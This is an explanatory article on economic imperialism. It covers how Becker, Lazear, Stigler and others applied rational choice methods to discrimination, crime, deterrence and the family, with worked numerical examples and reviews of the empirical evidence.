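# Economic imperialism: how economists took rational choice methods into other fields, and how those fields responded

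## What is economic imperialism, and what did economists export?

Economic imperialism is the use of economists' methods on subjects outside the traditional study of markets. From the 1950s on, economists, many of them at the University of Chicago, used tools they had built for studying prices and trade to analyze racial discrimination, crime, marriage, voting, court rulings and churchgoing. Some authors call it "economics imperialism". Critics use the word "imperialism" as an insult, but several leading practitioners adopted it.

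In *Economic Imperialism*, the Stanford labour economist Edward Lazear (1999) defined the practice as the extension of economics beyond its classical topics, which he listed as consumer choice, the theory of the firm, explicit markets, the macroeconomy and the fields that grew directly out of these. (The essay began as a working paper and appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2000.) His definition also covers economists who study what happens inside units that their predecessors had treated as wholes, such as how a firm decides whom to lay off or why a household stays together. Lazear admitted that the boundary is unclear, because Adam Smith and the other classical economists wrote about almost everything.

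The division between economics and the other social sciences was also fairly new. Grossbard-Shechtman and Clague (2001), in *The Expansion and Reorientation of Economics*, describe how American universities divided up the social sciences in the first half of the twentieth century: economists took marketed goods and services, political scientists took government and law, and sociologists took the family and voluntary associations such as churches. Sociologists left the economy alone partly to win acceptance in the universities; Harvard had no sociology department until 1931. On this reading, the economists who moved into other fields after 1960 were partly returning to subjects that economics had given up.

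### Maximization, equilibrium and efficiency

Lazear named three ingredients that economists took into other fields: people maximize, their behaviour settles into an equilibrium, and the analyst asks whether the result is efficient.

Maximization is the core of rational choice theory, which explains social outcomes as the result of people choosing what best serves their goals within their constraints. Economists describe those goals with a utility function, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person likes better. A person maximizes utility by choosing the available option with the highest number. A person who maximizes utility need not be selfish. Economists usually model altruism by letting one person's utility rise with another's, as a parent's might with a child's.

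Lazear's example is leisure. Gary Becker, the Chicago economist who did more than anyone to widen the subject, proposed in 1965 that people combine the goods they buy, $x$, with their own time, $t$, to produce what they actually consume, $z = f(x, t)$. An hour then has a price, roughly the wage the person could have earned in it. If a basketball game in the park is free and takes three hours, while a restaurant meal costs 80 dollars and takes one, then someone who earns 15 dollars an hour gives up 45 dollars in wages for the game and spends 95 dollars in all on the meal. For someone who earns 100 dollars an hour, the game costs 300 dollars and the meal 180. The game is therefore cheaper for the low earner and the meal for the high earner, even if their tastes are identical. Lazear used this to explain why high earners choose opera and yachting and low earners choose basketball and television.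 The pattern alone isn't enough to confirm his explanation, since high earners can also afford more opera tickets. Looking at rich people who don't have jobs would help separate the effect of the price of time from that of income.

An equilibrium is a state in which no one gains by changing their own behaviour, given what the others do. Lazear illustrated it with a survey by the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, who found that Californians were no happier than people elsewhere, despite the common belief that life in California is pleasant. Lazear wrote that an economist should expect something like this. If everyone had the same tastes and California were the better place to live, people would move there and bid up the price of land until the advantage was gone. If tastes differ, only the marginal resident (someone on the verge of moving) has to be indifferent, and everyone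 else is happier where they already live. The example illustrates the concept well because it draws attention to people's decisions to move, but it explains the survey less well. Once tastes differ, the argument puts no limit on the average happiness of either group, so it would also have fit a survey in which Californians were much happier.

Efficiency, in the strict sense that economists call Pareto optimality, is a state in which no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Lazear's work on personnel policy supplies a neat case. A worker with a right to the job earns a wage $W$, produces output worth $Q$ and could earn $A$ elsewhere. Say that $W$ is 60,000 dollars a year, $Q$ is 40,000 and $A$ is 50,000. The firm loses 20,000 by keeping the worker, and the worker would lose 10,000 by leaving, so a payment of 15,000 to go leaves both of them better off. In general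 a deal exists whenever the worker's loss is smaller than the firm's saving:

$$W - A < W - Q, \quad \text{that is,} \quad A > Q.$$

The wage cancels out, so the two sides can reach a deal exactly when the worker is more productive somewhere else. If $A$ were only 30,000, the worker would want at least 30,000 to leave, the firm would offer at most 20,000, and the worker would rightly stay.

When a model predicts a wasteful outcome, the modeller has usually ruled out, perhaps without noticing, some trade that would have helped everyone. Lazear valued the way this leads economists to ask what blocked the trade. The answer is often transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining and enforcing agreements.

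Lazear also slipped into a looser sense of efficiency, in which total gains exceed total losses but some people may still lose. He held that the custom of young passengers giving up their bus seats to old ones is efficient, because the old passenger gains more than the young one loses. But no money changes hands, so the young passenger, who now has to stand, is worse off. Economists who write about law often use efficiency in this second sense, to mean the greatest total wealth.

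### Why Becker held preferences fixed

A generation before Lazear, Becker (1976) gave his own list in the opening essay of *The Economic Approach to Human Behavior*. He described the heart of the approach as maximizing behaviour, market equilibrium and stable preferences, "used relentlessly and unflinchingly". His list differs from Lazear's only in including stable preferences instead of efficiency. Becker assumed that what people want changes little over time and differs little between rich and poor, or even between cultures.

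Becker's assumption that preferences are fixed applied to deeper objects of choice, such as health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy, which households produce from goods and time. It would be absurd as a claim about oranges or cars. He insisted on it because an analyst who may change people's tastes at will can explain anything. His example was the American birth rate, which rose sharply in the late 1940s and then, within a few years, began a long decline. Commentators attributed the rise to a renewed desire for large families and the fall to a reluctance to be tied down by children, but in each case the only evidence for the new taste was the behaviour it was supposed to explain. If preferences are fixed, the economist has to find a change in prices, incomes or information instead.

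"Prices" here includes shadow prices, meaning the time and other resources a person gives up for something no shop sells. A longer wait at the doctor's office raises the price of seeing a doctor, and Becker expected it to reduce visits as a higher fee would. Information is also costly to acquire, so people study a house more carefully than a sofa, and an uninformed choice may be sensible if learning more would have cost too much.

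Becker and his Chicago colleague George Stigler pushed the assumption hardest in a joint article. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and then went after a case that looked fatal to them. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it becomes. Stigler and Becker replied that the taste stays put and the listener gets better at listening. Past listening builds up a stock of skill, which they called music capital, and this raises the enjoyment that an hour of music yields. The shadow price of a unit of music appreciation is

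$$\pi = \frac{w}{MP} - A,$$

where $w$ is the hourly wage, $MP$ is the extra appreciation from one more hour, and $A$ (no relation to the worker's alternative above) is the value of the listening time that today's practice will save later. As skill grows, $MP$ rises and the first term falls. $A$ shrinks with age as well, because fewer years remain in which to use the skill, and that pushes the price back up. Stigler and Becker argued that the first effect wins while people are young. Appreciation gets cheaper, so they consume more of it.

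Nobody observes music capital directly, so saying that someone has built it up may add nothing to saying that she has come to like music. The best reply is that Stigler and Becker drew implications for addiction that could turn out false. In a harmful addiction, past use runs down the stock of capital and makes each unit of euphoria more expensive. Heroin users whose demand barely responds to price will then take more heroin and get less euphoria from it, and a tax will do little to cut their use. A tax on a beneficial habit should cut it a good deal. Stigler and Becker granted that their general thesis can't be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains.

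Becker acknowledged a related danger in his approach, which assumes that when people pass up an apparent gain, some hidden cost, monetary or psychic, made it not worth having. He called this "almost tautological" and compared it to the way physicists assume unobserved uses of energy to keep the total constant. He argued that fixed preferences keep the system from becoming empty, so his defence relies heavily on them. He later abandoned the assumption for a model in which social life shapes preferences, a change that Grossbard-Shechtman and Clague credit to his frequent exchanges with sociologists, above all his Chicago colleague James Coleman.

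### From Souter to Lazear

The phrase "economic imperialism" is older than the practice, and it first meant nearly the opposite. *Defending Marshall's 'Masterpiece'* (Endres and Donoghue, 2010) traces its first use in economics to Ralph Souter, a New Zealander who taught at Columbia University. In *Prolegomena to relativity economics* (1933), Souter called for an "enlightened and democratic" economic imperialism whose practitioners would enter neighbouring fields "not to enslave them" but to help them grow. He thought economics depended on sociology and psychology and could advance only along with them.

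Souter was criticising Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics, who had just redefined economics as the study of "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means". Souter found this definition empty and too formal. But it later gave economists a justification for moving into other fields, since ends and scarce means are found in every area of life. Robbins himself, as Becker noted, kept mostly to the market sector after his first chapter.

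In *Economics*, a lecture whose full title asks whether economics is "the imperial science", Stigler (1984) answered that it was, since it had taken up the central problems of neighbouring disciplines "without any invitations". He suggested, "with limited confidence", that this expansion came so late, fifty years after Robbins's definition, because economic theory first had to become abstract. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had reduced an economic problem to goals and obstacles by 1907, but good universities began only around 1940 to produce students who could use economics as a general tool for analysing maximizing behaviour. Stigler also reported resistance within economics, where his senior colleagues disliked the whole enterprise.

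The economist Jack Hirshleifer wrote in 1985 that the discipline's categories were "truly universal in applicability". Mäki and Marchionni quote this line in *Is geographical economics imperializing economic geography?* alongside complaints from geographers who felt colonised. Fifteen years after Hirshleifer, Lazear proudly opened by calling economics the premier social science "by almost any market test".

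### Lazear's test of success

Lazear applied a market test to economic imperialism, writing that it succeeds if it changes what other people do. Scholars in another field may adopt the economic approach, or economists may take over the topic and displace them, "forcing non-economists out of business, as it were". Finance was his clearest case of displacement. Until the 1960s, finance professors in business schools mostly described banks and sorted assets into classes. By the time Lazear wrote, financial economists had replaced nearly all of them. But he acknowledged that psychologists still dominated marketing and that economists had not won over most specialists in organizational behaviour.

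Lazear sometimes applied the test generously. He argued that economics had had some effect on sociology because there was enough literature for two sociologists, James Baron and Michael Hannan, to survey in 1994. Yet by his own account, they had found that sociologists' attention to economics went mostly to human capital theory (the treatment of education as an investment) and to critiques of it. Sociologists can critique a theory without adopting it. Stigler had proposed a harder standard, that a field should explain and predict better with economic analysis than without it. Mäki and Marchionni call Lazear's criterion sociological because it measures adoption, and whether adoption shows a method to be sound is a separate question.

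In his essay, Lazear also conceded that rigour requires simplifying assumptions, which narrow what the researcher sees. For that reason, he thought, people in disciplines that take a wider view, such as sociology, anthropology and possibly psychology, may spot important questions more readily than economists do but be "worse at providing answers". He regarded this as a sensible division of labour. His own work supports the first part of his claim, since sociologists had discussed peer pressure and social norms for decades before he modelled them in 1992.

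Becker conceded less. He accepted that other disciplines would keep supplying important concepts and techniques, but he said the economic approach had so far explained little about some subjects, such as the causes of war, because of "limited effort and not lack of relevance". Stigler was more doubtful. He listed nationalism and religious piety among the forces that economists could not yet explain. After studying the origins of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, he said he could hardly improve on Homer's habit of explaining events by invoking the gods.

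### Founding works, by receiving field

- **Politics:** Kenneth Arrow, *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951); Anthony Downs, *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957); James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, *The Calculus of Consent* (1962); Mancur Olson, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965)
- **International relations:** Thomas Schelling, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960)
- **Discrimination:** Gary Becker, *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957)
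- **History:** Alfred Conrad and John Meyer, "The Economics of Slavery in the Ante-Bellum South" (1958)
- **Law:** Ronald Coase, "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960); Richard Posner, *Economic Analysis of Law* (1973)
- **Population and the family:** Gary Becker, "An Economic Analysis of Fertility" (1960) and *A Treatise on the Family* (1981)
- **Education:** Gary Becker, "Investment in Human Capital" (1962)
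- **Crime:** Gary Becker, "Crime and Punishment" (1968)
- **Health:** Victor Fuchs, *Who Shall Live?* (1974)
- **Religion:** Corry Azzi and Ronald Ehrenberg, "Household Allocation of Time and Church Attendance" (1975)

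## Can price theory explain discrimination and crime?

Becker first went beyond the usual subjects of economics in his doctoral thesis on racial discrimination, which he turned into *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Economists had written little about the subject. Becker's encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic* attributes this to their reluctance to explain anything large by "exploitation", which was how many other writers accounted for the low earnings of minorities. He instead used price theory, the analysis of how prices steer people's choices and how those choices in turn set prices. He treated prejudice as a taste and measured its strength by how much money a person would give up to indulge it.

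### Becker's prejudiced employer

In Becker's model, a prejudiced employer acts as if Black workers cost more than they do. If their wage is $w$, he treats it as $w(1+d)$, where $d$ is his discrimination coefficient. An employer with no prejudice has $d = 0$.

Suppose that white workers earn 20 dollars an hour, Black workers earn 16, and every worker produces goods worth 22 an hour. There are 150 Black workers and two firms. The owner of Firm B has no prejudice and hires only Black workers because they are cheaper, but he has room for just 100. The other 50 have to find work at Firm A, whose owner has a discrimination coefficient of 0.25. He treats a Black worker's 16-dollar wage as if it were 16 × 1.25 = 20 dollars, the same as a white worker's, so he is just willing to hire them. At 17 dollars he would hire none of them, which is why the wage stays at 16.

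Firm B makes 6 dollars an hour on each worker, while Firm A makes 2 on each white worker. This gives B's owner a reason to expand and investors a reason to set up more firms like B. Once unprejudiced firms have room for all 150 Black workers, they bid against each other until the Black wage reaches 20 dollars. The wage gap disappears, but the prejudice and segregation remain, since Firm A can keep an all-white workforce at no cost to its owner when wages are equal.

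The example also illustrates the model's least obvious prediction, that the size of the wage gap depends on the marginal employer (the most prejudiced one whom Black workers still need), not the average employer. If the minority is small and there are enough tolerant firms, wages can be equal even where prejudice is widespread. If the minority grows, some of its members have to work for less tolerant employers, and the gap widens.

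Becker expected equal-pay rules to replace low pay for Black workers with unemployment. An employer loses money by turning away a Black worker only while Black workers earn less than white workers. If a law or union contract makes their wages equal, discrimination no longer costs the employer anything.

### Arrow's objection

The theorist Kenneth Arrow saw that the argument implies that competition should eliminate discrimination. Yet wage gaps between Black and white Americans had lasted for generations in an economy that Becker and his colleagues regarded as mostly competitive. Charles and Guryan (2007), in *Prejudice and the Economics of Discrimination*, quote Arrow's 1972 verdict that the employer model "predicts the absence of the phenomenon it was designed to explain".

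Lazear, who presented the model as one of the best examples of what economists could do with "non-economic" issues, accepted the point. He wrote that persistent gaps suggest that other explanations are needed, such as discrimination by consumers or discrimination that people face before they start work. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) likewise held that employees and customers are far more important sources of discrimination than employers. Competition does less to reduce discrimination by customers. If car buyers avoid Black salesmen, an unprejudiced dealer who hires them loses sales and gains no advantage over his rivals.

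Prejudice among fellow workers has a different result. When white workers want extra pay to work beside Black workers, it is cheapest for a firm to hire only one race. In *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, Arrow (1971) derived both segregation and equal wages from this kind of prejudice. He noted that the segregation matched observation but the equal wages did not.

Other theorists saved the employer model by relaxing its assumptions. If looking for work takes time and money, for example, a Black worker can't easily find out which firms are tolerant, and a prejudiced employer can underpay him because changing jobs is hard. Charles and Guryan offered a reply to Arrow that doesn't depend on job search being difficult. Arrow's argument depends on the assumption that a bigoted owner who closes his firm stops caring about race once he becomes an employee. If he keeps his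 prejudice, he may prefer staying in business at a lower profit to working alongside Black colleagues.

### Statistical discrimination

In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Arrow developed an explanation that doesn't require prejudice at all. In statistical discrimination, an employer who can't observe an applicant's skill uses the average of the applicant's group to fill in what he doesn't know. Suppose he has a test score $y$. His best guess of the applicant's skill is

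$$\hat{q} = \gamma y + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{q},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average skill of the group and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of the test. Take two applicants who both score 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.6. If the employer believes that one comes from a group averaging 60 and the other from a group averaging 50, he rates the first at 66 and the second at 62. A perfectly reliable test would put both at 70.

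If an employer's beliefs about group averages are right, competition does not stop him from using them, because a rival who ignored them would make worse guesses and earn less. This answers Arrow's objection to Becker. But an employer whose guesses are right on average pays each group what it produces on average, so the model explains why able individuals are treated unfairly much better than it explains why a whole group earns less than its skills warrant.

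False beliefs about a minority's productivity would lead employers to underpay its members, but better-informed rivals could then profit by hiring them. A belief that makes itself true is harder for competition to correct. As Becker explained in his lecture, if employers and teachers expect little of a minority, its members have less reason to invest in education and training, which makes the low expectations accurate. No single employer could then profit by abandoning those expectations.

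### Wages and job applications

Half a century passed before anyone directly tested Becker's predictions about prejudice and wages. Charles and Guryan measured prejudice using the General Social Survey, which had asked white Americans between 1972 and 2004 about matters such as interracial marriage and whether they would vote for a Black president. They left out questions about government policy, because someone may oppose public spending for reasons unrelated to race. They then estimated the Black-white wage gap in each of about 45 states from federal survey data on full-time male workers from 1977 to 2002, adjusting for education and experience.

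Charles and Guryan couldn't identify the marginal employer, so they estimated marginal prejudice from survey responses. If a tenth of a state's workforce was Black, they used the white respondent at the tenth percentile of prejudice, counting up from the least prejudiced. A state's wage gap was related to this marginal prejudice but had no statistically significant relation to average prejudice. A one-standard-deviation rise in marginal prejudice was associated with relative Black wages about 2.8 percent lower, which is 23 percent of the typical gap. When they included several points of the prejudice distribution in the same regression, the tenth percentile predicted the gap, but the median and the ninetieth percentile did not. The gap was also wider where Black workers made up more of the workforce, as Becker had predicted.

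Data on public welfare spending also make a coincidence less likely. Spending per Black resident was lower in states where the most prejudiced whites were more prejudiced, while the level of prejudice at the tenth percentile made no difference. Workers can avoid the most prejudiced employers by working for someone else, but they can't avoid the effects of those people's votes. In the published version of the study, *Prejudice and Wages* (2008), Charles and Guryan attributed a quarter of the racial wage gap to prejudice.

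This is the best evidence for Becker's model, but it compares only about 45 states. Much of the variation is between the South and the rest of the country, which also differed in schooling and many other ways. Charles and Guryan got similar results when they added test scores, and when they looked only at Southern states and controlled for school quality. They acknowledged that they could think of no source of random variation in prejudice at one percentile but not another, so something else correlated with prejudice may account for part of the quarter.

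Experiments with fictitious job applications avoid that problem because the researchers assign race at random. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. They sampled up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and aimed to send each job four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. They randomized work history, education and other details separately. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 percent of the white applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black applicants.

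The gap of about 2 percentage points varied greatly from firm to firm. The worst fifth of companies accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues could identify 23 companies as discriminators while expecting no more than about one of them to be a false alarm. Car dealers and related businesses were among the worst, with an average gap of 4 points. Gaps were larger in sectors where jobs involve dealing with people, as the theory of customer prejudice implies. They were smaller at more profitable firms, as Becker would have expected, though profitable firms may simply have better-run personnel departments. (Companies that handled applicants centrally had much smaller gaps.)

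The experiment can't separate taste from statistical discrimination. An employer who dislikes Black people and one who holds a low opinion of their average skill both fail to call back Black applicants. Kline and colleagues set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated", since American law forbids both kinds of discrimination. Becker's sorting mechanism also requires Black job seekers to be able to tell which firms to avoid, and Kline and colleagues doubted that they can.

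Sociologists generally define discrimination as differential treatment by race, whether or not anyone intends it or feels any animus, according to Conversable Economist's *How Economists and Sociologists See Racial Discrimination Differently* (2020). That definition covers much that the wage model leaves out. Becker guessed that perhaps more than half of the earnings difference came from what Black Americans brought to the labour market, mainly fewer years of schooling in worse schools, and he attributed part of this to discrimination by governments. He also conceded that economists were "unlikely to be of great value" in explaining how prejudice forms. Arrow went further in *What Has Economics to Say about Racial Discrimination?* (1998), doubting that the tools of a single discipline could explain something that pervades every part of a society.

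### Crime as a gamble

Becker became interested in crime in the 1960s while driving to Columbia University, late for a student's oral examination. He weighed the price of a car park against the chance and size of a fine, and parked on the street. He didn't get a ticket. Walking to the examination, he realized that city officials had probably made a similar calculation about drivers like him. He then asked the student to work out the best strategy for both drivers and the city.

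The prevailing view among intellectuals at the time, as Becker remembered it, was that mental illness and social oppression caused crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what he could get by spending his time in some other way. The expected utility is

$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y),$$

where $p$ is the probability of conviction, $Y$ is the offender's income from the offence, including any thrill, $f$ is the punishment converted into money, and $U$ is his utility function. With probability $p$ he ends up with $Y - f$, and otherwise he keeps $Y$. Raising either $p$ or $f$ makes the offence less attractive, and so does a better-paid legal job, which improves the alternative.

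The other half of the essay concerns what the state should do. Becker added up the losses that crime causes:

$$L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b\,p f O.$$

Here $O$ is the number of offences, $D$ is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and $C$ is the cost of police and courts. The last term is the cost of punishment, where $b$ is close to zero for fines, which only transfer money, and above 1 for prison, which costs taxpayers as well as prisoners. Because catching offenders is expensive, total loss is usually lowest when some crime goes unpunished. Becker admitted that it sounded strange to ask how many offences a society should permit.

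The advice to pair large penalties with rare detection follows from this sum. Halving $p$ and doubling $f$ leaves the expected punishment $pf$ unchanged, so offenders who are risk neutral, caring only about the average outcome, commit as many offences as before. The harm and the cost of punishment stay the same, while spending on police and courts falls. The same reasoning applies at the new values, and can be repeated until $p$ is close to zero and $f$ is enormous.

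Attitudes to risk can strengthen the argument or overturn it. For an offence with $Y$ = 10,000 dollars, a 20 percent chance of a 3,600 dollar fine and a 10 percent chance of a 7,200 dollar fine both give an expected fine of 720 dollars. The table gives the certain sum that each type of offender would value as much as each gamble.

| Offender | Utility function | 20% chance of losing 3,600 | 10% chance of losing 7,200 |
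|---|---|---:|---:|
| Risk neutral | $U = Y$ | 9,280 | 9,280 |
| Risk averse | $U = \sqrt{Y}$ | 9,216 | 9,080 |
| Risk preferring | $U = Y^2$ | 9,391 | 9,528 |

A rare, heavy fine deters risk-averse offenders more than a frequent, light one, so the state saves money and prevents more crime. But it makes the offence more attractive to offenders who enjoy risk.

Becker's model favors severe penalties with a low chance of conviction only if offenders do not prefer risk, a condition people often forget when they credit him with that advice. He thought real felons did prefer risk. Judges and lawyers commonly held that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and early statistical work on seven felonies in American states pointed the same way. In Becker's model, that pattern implies a preference for risk, and the best policy for such offenders is a moderate penalty with a real chance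 of conviction. Severe penalties also have practical limits. Juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is savage, and if kidnapping carries the same sentence as murder, a kidnapper has little reason to leave his victim alive.

### Certainty and severity

Later research has mostly supported certainty of punishment over severity as a deterrent. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the field in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found far more consistent evidence that certainty deters than that severity does. He concluded that deterrence can't justify very long prison sentences. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary similarly found that crime responds to the number of police and the quality of legal jobs, but found much less evidence that it responds to harsher sanctions.

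If harsher punishment deters crime, offending should drop when people turn 18, because in Florida, as elsewhere in the United States, they then usually face adult courts and much heavier penalties. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2017), David Lee and McCrary used arrest records to estimate that the odds of offending fell by about 2 percent at that age, and they could rule out a fall of 11 percent or more. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) found a larger effect in California. They compared people who had two "strikes", and so faced 25 years to life for a third, with similar offenders who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of a lesser crime. The threat reduced felony arrests by 17 to 20 percent, a modest reduction for such an extreme penalty.

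So the advice fails as a general rule, though the broader claim that offenders respond to incentives holds up. Becker's explanation for the failure is more doubtful. He inferred that offenders love risk from the same pattern he was trying to explain, and impatience would explain it equally well. If someone cares about each year ahead a fifth less than the year before it, a ten-year sentence deters him about as much as 4.5 years would if he gave every year full weight, and a twenty-year sentence about as much as 4.9. Doubling the sentence therefore adds 11 percent to the deterrent, whereas doubling the chance of conviction doubles it. Many offenders also don't know what the penalties are.

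Even the evidence on certainty corresponds only loosely to Becker's $p$, the probability of conviction, because most of the good studies measure police numbers or police presence. Nagin pointed out that an officer standing on a corner can prevent a robbery without arresting anyone, because the robber sees no opportunity worth taking. That kind of policing doesn't fill courts or prisons, so it costs less than the equation suggests.

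### When a fine becomes a price

*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, challenged a more basic assumption, that a penalty always discourages the behaviour it punishes. It describes an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about 3 dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

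Late arrivals at the six centres rose and within a few weeks settled at roughly twice the old rate. When the centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness stayed high. There was no such change at the four other centres. One explanation Gneezy and Rustichini considered is that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers and now saw the extra time as a service they could buy. Another is that parents had been unsure what the centre might do to latecomers, and inferred from the small fine that the worst penalty was mild.

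An economist can fit either story into Becker's formula after the fact. If guilt is part of the cost of being late, a fine that removes 5 dollars' worth of guilt and adds 3 dollars in cash lowers the price. Becker said that conscience stops many people from committing profitable crimes, but he gave no reason to expect it to weaken when a fine is introduced. Anyone using the model in the ordinary way would have predicted fewer late parents. The experiment doesn't show that fines in general backfire, because this one was tiny and applied to a minor discourtesy. A charge of 100 shekels might well have made parents arrive on time.

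### What criminologists knew and what Becker added

The belief that certainty matters more than severity was about two centuries old when Becker wrote. He traced it to the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria and quoted a remark from 1965 that certainty of detection "is far more important than severity of punishment". Becker added a way to combine police budgets, prison costs, fines and legal wages in one calculation, and to see which policies depend on which assumptions about offenders. By his account, the United States Sentencing Commission used the economic analysis of crime when it drew up rules for federal judges.

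He was less fair to what criminologists knew about how people come to offend. He claimed that a useful theory could do without anomie (the breakdown of shared norms) and differential association (the idea that people learn crime from those around them). His formula allowed for such influences, since $O$ also depends on a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law. But he didn't explain what determines that willingness, and the behavior of the Haifa parents suggests that the penalty itself can affect it.

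Criminologists and economists have since borrowed from each other. In *The Reasoning Criminal* (1986), the criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke adopted the idea of an offender who weighs costs and benefits, but assumed he was hurried and poorly informed, and studied his choices one type of crime at a time. Economists began to model how other people's behaviour affects an offender's choices. Lazear describes a model by Raaj Sah in which each crime makes the next one safer to commit, because police who are chasing one offender can't chase another. Denise DiPasquale and Edward Glaeser applied the same idea to riots. Someone who expects to riot alone stays at home for fear of arrest, but he may join in if he expects a crowd, so a small change in beliefs can start a riot in a quiet city. Lazear noted that such models are incomplete, because they leave out what changes the beliefs.

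## What did the economics of the family get right and wrong?

Becker's *A Treatise on the Family* (1981) applied price theory to marriage, divorce, childbearing and inheritance. Lazear judged the project a success and wrote in 1999 that ideas once thought "bizarre and almost comical" had become standard. By then, though, economists had strong evidence against one of Becker's main assumptions, that a family acts as if it had a single set of preferences. In rich countries, birth rates had also stopped following incomes and women's wages in the way the theory had led people to expect.

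### The household as a small factory

The *Treatise* built on Becker's earlier model of goods and time, in which the cost of an activity includes the wages a person gives up to do it. *A Theory of the Allocation of Time* (Becker 1965) compared the household to a small factory and counted child care among the products that take a lot of time.

Suppose that raising a child takes 5,000 dollars of goods and 1,000 hours of a parent's time each year, while running a car takes 8,000 dollars and 100 hours. For a parent who could earn 10 dollars an hour, the child costs 15,000 dollars a year, including forgone wages, and the car costs 9,000. At 30 dollars an hour, the child costs 35,000 and the car 11,000. The child therefore costs as much as 1.7 cars at the lower wage and 3.2 cars at the higher one.

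A higher wage also makes the family richer, and richer families may want more children. Becker's theory therefore predicts that the effect on births depends on where the money comes from. An inheritance raises income without making time more expensive, so it should lead to more births. A raise for the parent who looks after the children also makes that parent's time more expensive, so births may fall. The evidence fits this quite well. Becker cited the economist Jacob Mincer, who used the wife's potential wage as the price of children and found that it had an important effect on how many a couple had. Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Fertility*, report that births usually rise in studies that isolate an increase in men's income.

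Parents can also change how they raise children. Becker expected a mother to use more nurseries, babysitters and pre-cooked food as her time became more valuable. He used the same reasoning to explain why Americans supposedly wasted food but kept close track of their time, which was valuable relative to goods in the United States.

### Why spouses specialize

A couple can also divide the work between them. Suppose Anna and Ben each have 40 hours a week, and their home needs 60 units of housework. Anna earns 24 dollars an hour and can do 3 units of housework an hour. Ben earns 20 dollars an hour and can do 2 units. Anna is better at both paid work and housework, but a unit of housework costs the couple 8 dollars in lost wages if she does it and 10 dollars if he does, so she has what economists call a comparative advantage in housework.

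| Who does the housework | Anna's paid hours | Ben's paid hours | Weekly earnings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anna | 20 | 40 | $1,280 |
| Both, for 12 hours each | 28 | 28 | $1,232 |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | $1,160 |

Becker thought that practice would make the division of labor between spouses sharper. Two identical spouses might each earn 20 dollars an hour in a half-time job, but 26 in a full-time one because of the experience they would gain. Together they would earn 800 dollars a week from two half-time jobs, but 1,040 from one full-time job. They gain by specializing even though neither starts with an advantage, and the gain is the same whichever of them stays at home.

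In his Nobel lecture, Becker said that either slight biological differences in child-rearing or a little discrimination against women could produce a division of labour along gender lines, and that his analysis couldn't determine which mattered more. This position is more careful than critics sometimes suggest. It also means that the existence of housewives isn't evidence that the arrangement is natural. If employers pay women slightly less, couples respond by keeping wives at home, and after ten years the wives really do have less work experience.

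The table shows the couple's combined earnings but not what happens to Anna if the marriage ends. The American economist Barbara Bergmann made this point in *The Economic Risks of Being a Housewife* (1981). A wife who has spent twenty years getting better at housework has a skill that few employers will pay much for, while her husband keeps his higher wage. Becker recognized part of the problem, since he held that no-fault divorce hurts women with children whose husbands leave. But a wife who foresees the danger may keep a job even though it lowers the couple's income today, and her choice would be a mistake in a model that maximizes joint income.

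Specialization is risky even in a lasting marriage. The sociologist Valerie Oppenheimer argued in *Women's Employment and the Gain to Marriage* (1997) that a small household with one earner has no replacement if he dies, falls ill or loses his job. Earlier families had often coped by sending their children to work. She also disputed the inference that women who can support themselves have little reason to marry, and put more weight on the worsening job prospects of young men.

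Becker replied that his theory explains why wives took jobs: families became smaller, divorce became more common and women could earn more, so full-time housework became less worthwhile. This accounts for the direction of the change, but not for why couples with two careers marry at all, if the main gain from marriage is the division of labour. Economists have to explain those marriages by other gains, such as sharing a home and enjoying children together.

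Becker's predictions about divorce did better. He expected rich couples to divorce less than poor ones, contrary to popular belief, because they had more to lose, and studies in many countries found that they did. Lazear also points out that couples become less likely to divorce the longer they have been married, just as workers become less likely to leave a job the longer they have held it. Both economists attributed this to investments that are worth something only within the relationship, with children as the main example in marriage. But badly matched couples also tend to separate early, which would produce the same pattern even without such investments.

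### Rotten kids

A household that maximizes its joint income needs its members to cooperate. Becker used the "rotten kid theorem" to explain why selfish members would. Bergstrom (2005) explains in *The Rotten Kid Theorem* that, under the theorem, if a caring head of household gives money to all the other members, each of them does best by maximizing the family's total income, however selfish they are.

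Suppose a father earns 60,000 dollars and his grown daughter earns 40,000. He cares about her as much as himself, so he gives her 10,000 and each of them spends 50,000. She now sees a way to make 5,000 dollars that would cost him 10,000. If she takes it, the family has only 95,000 dollars, her father reduces his gift, and she ends up with 47,500. She is better off passing up the 5,000 dollars, even if she doesn't care about him at all.

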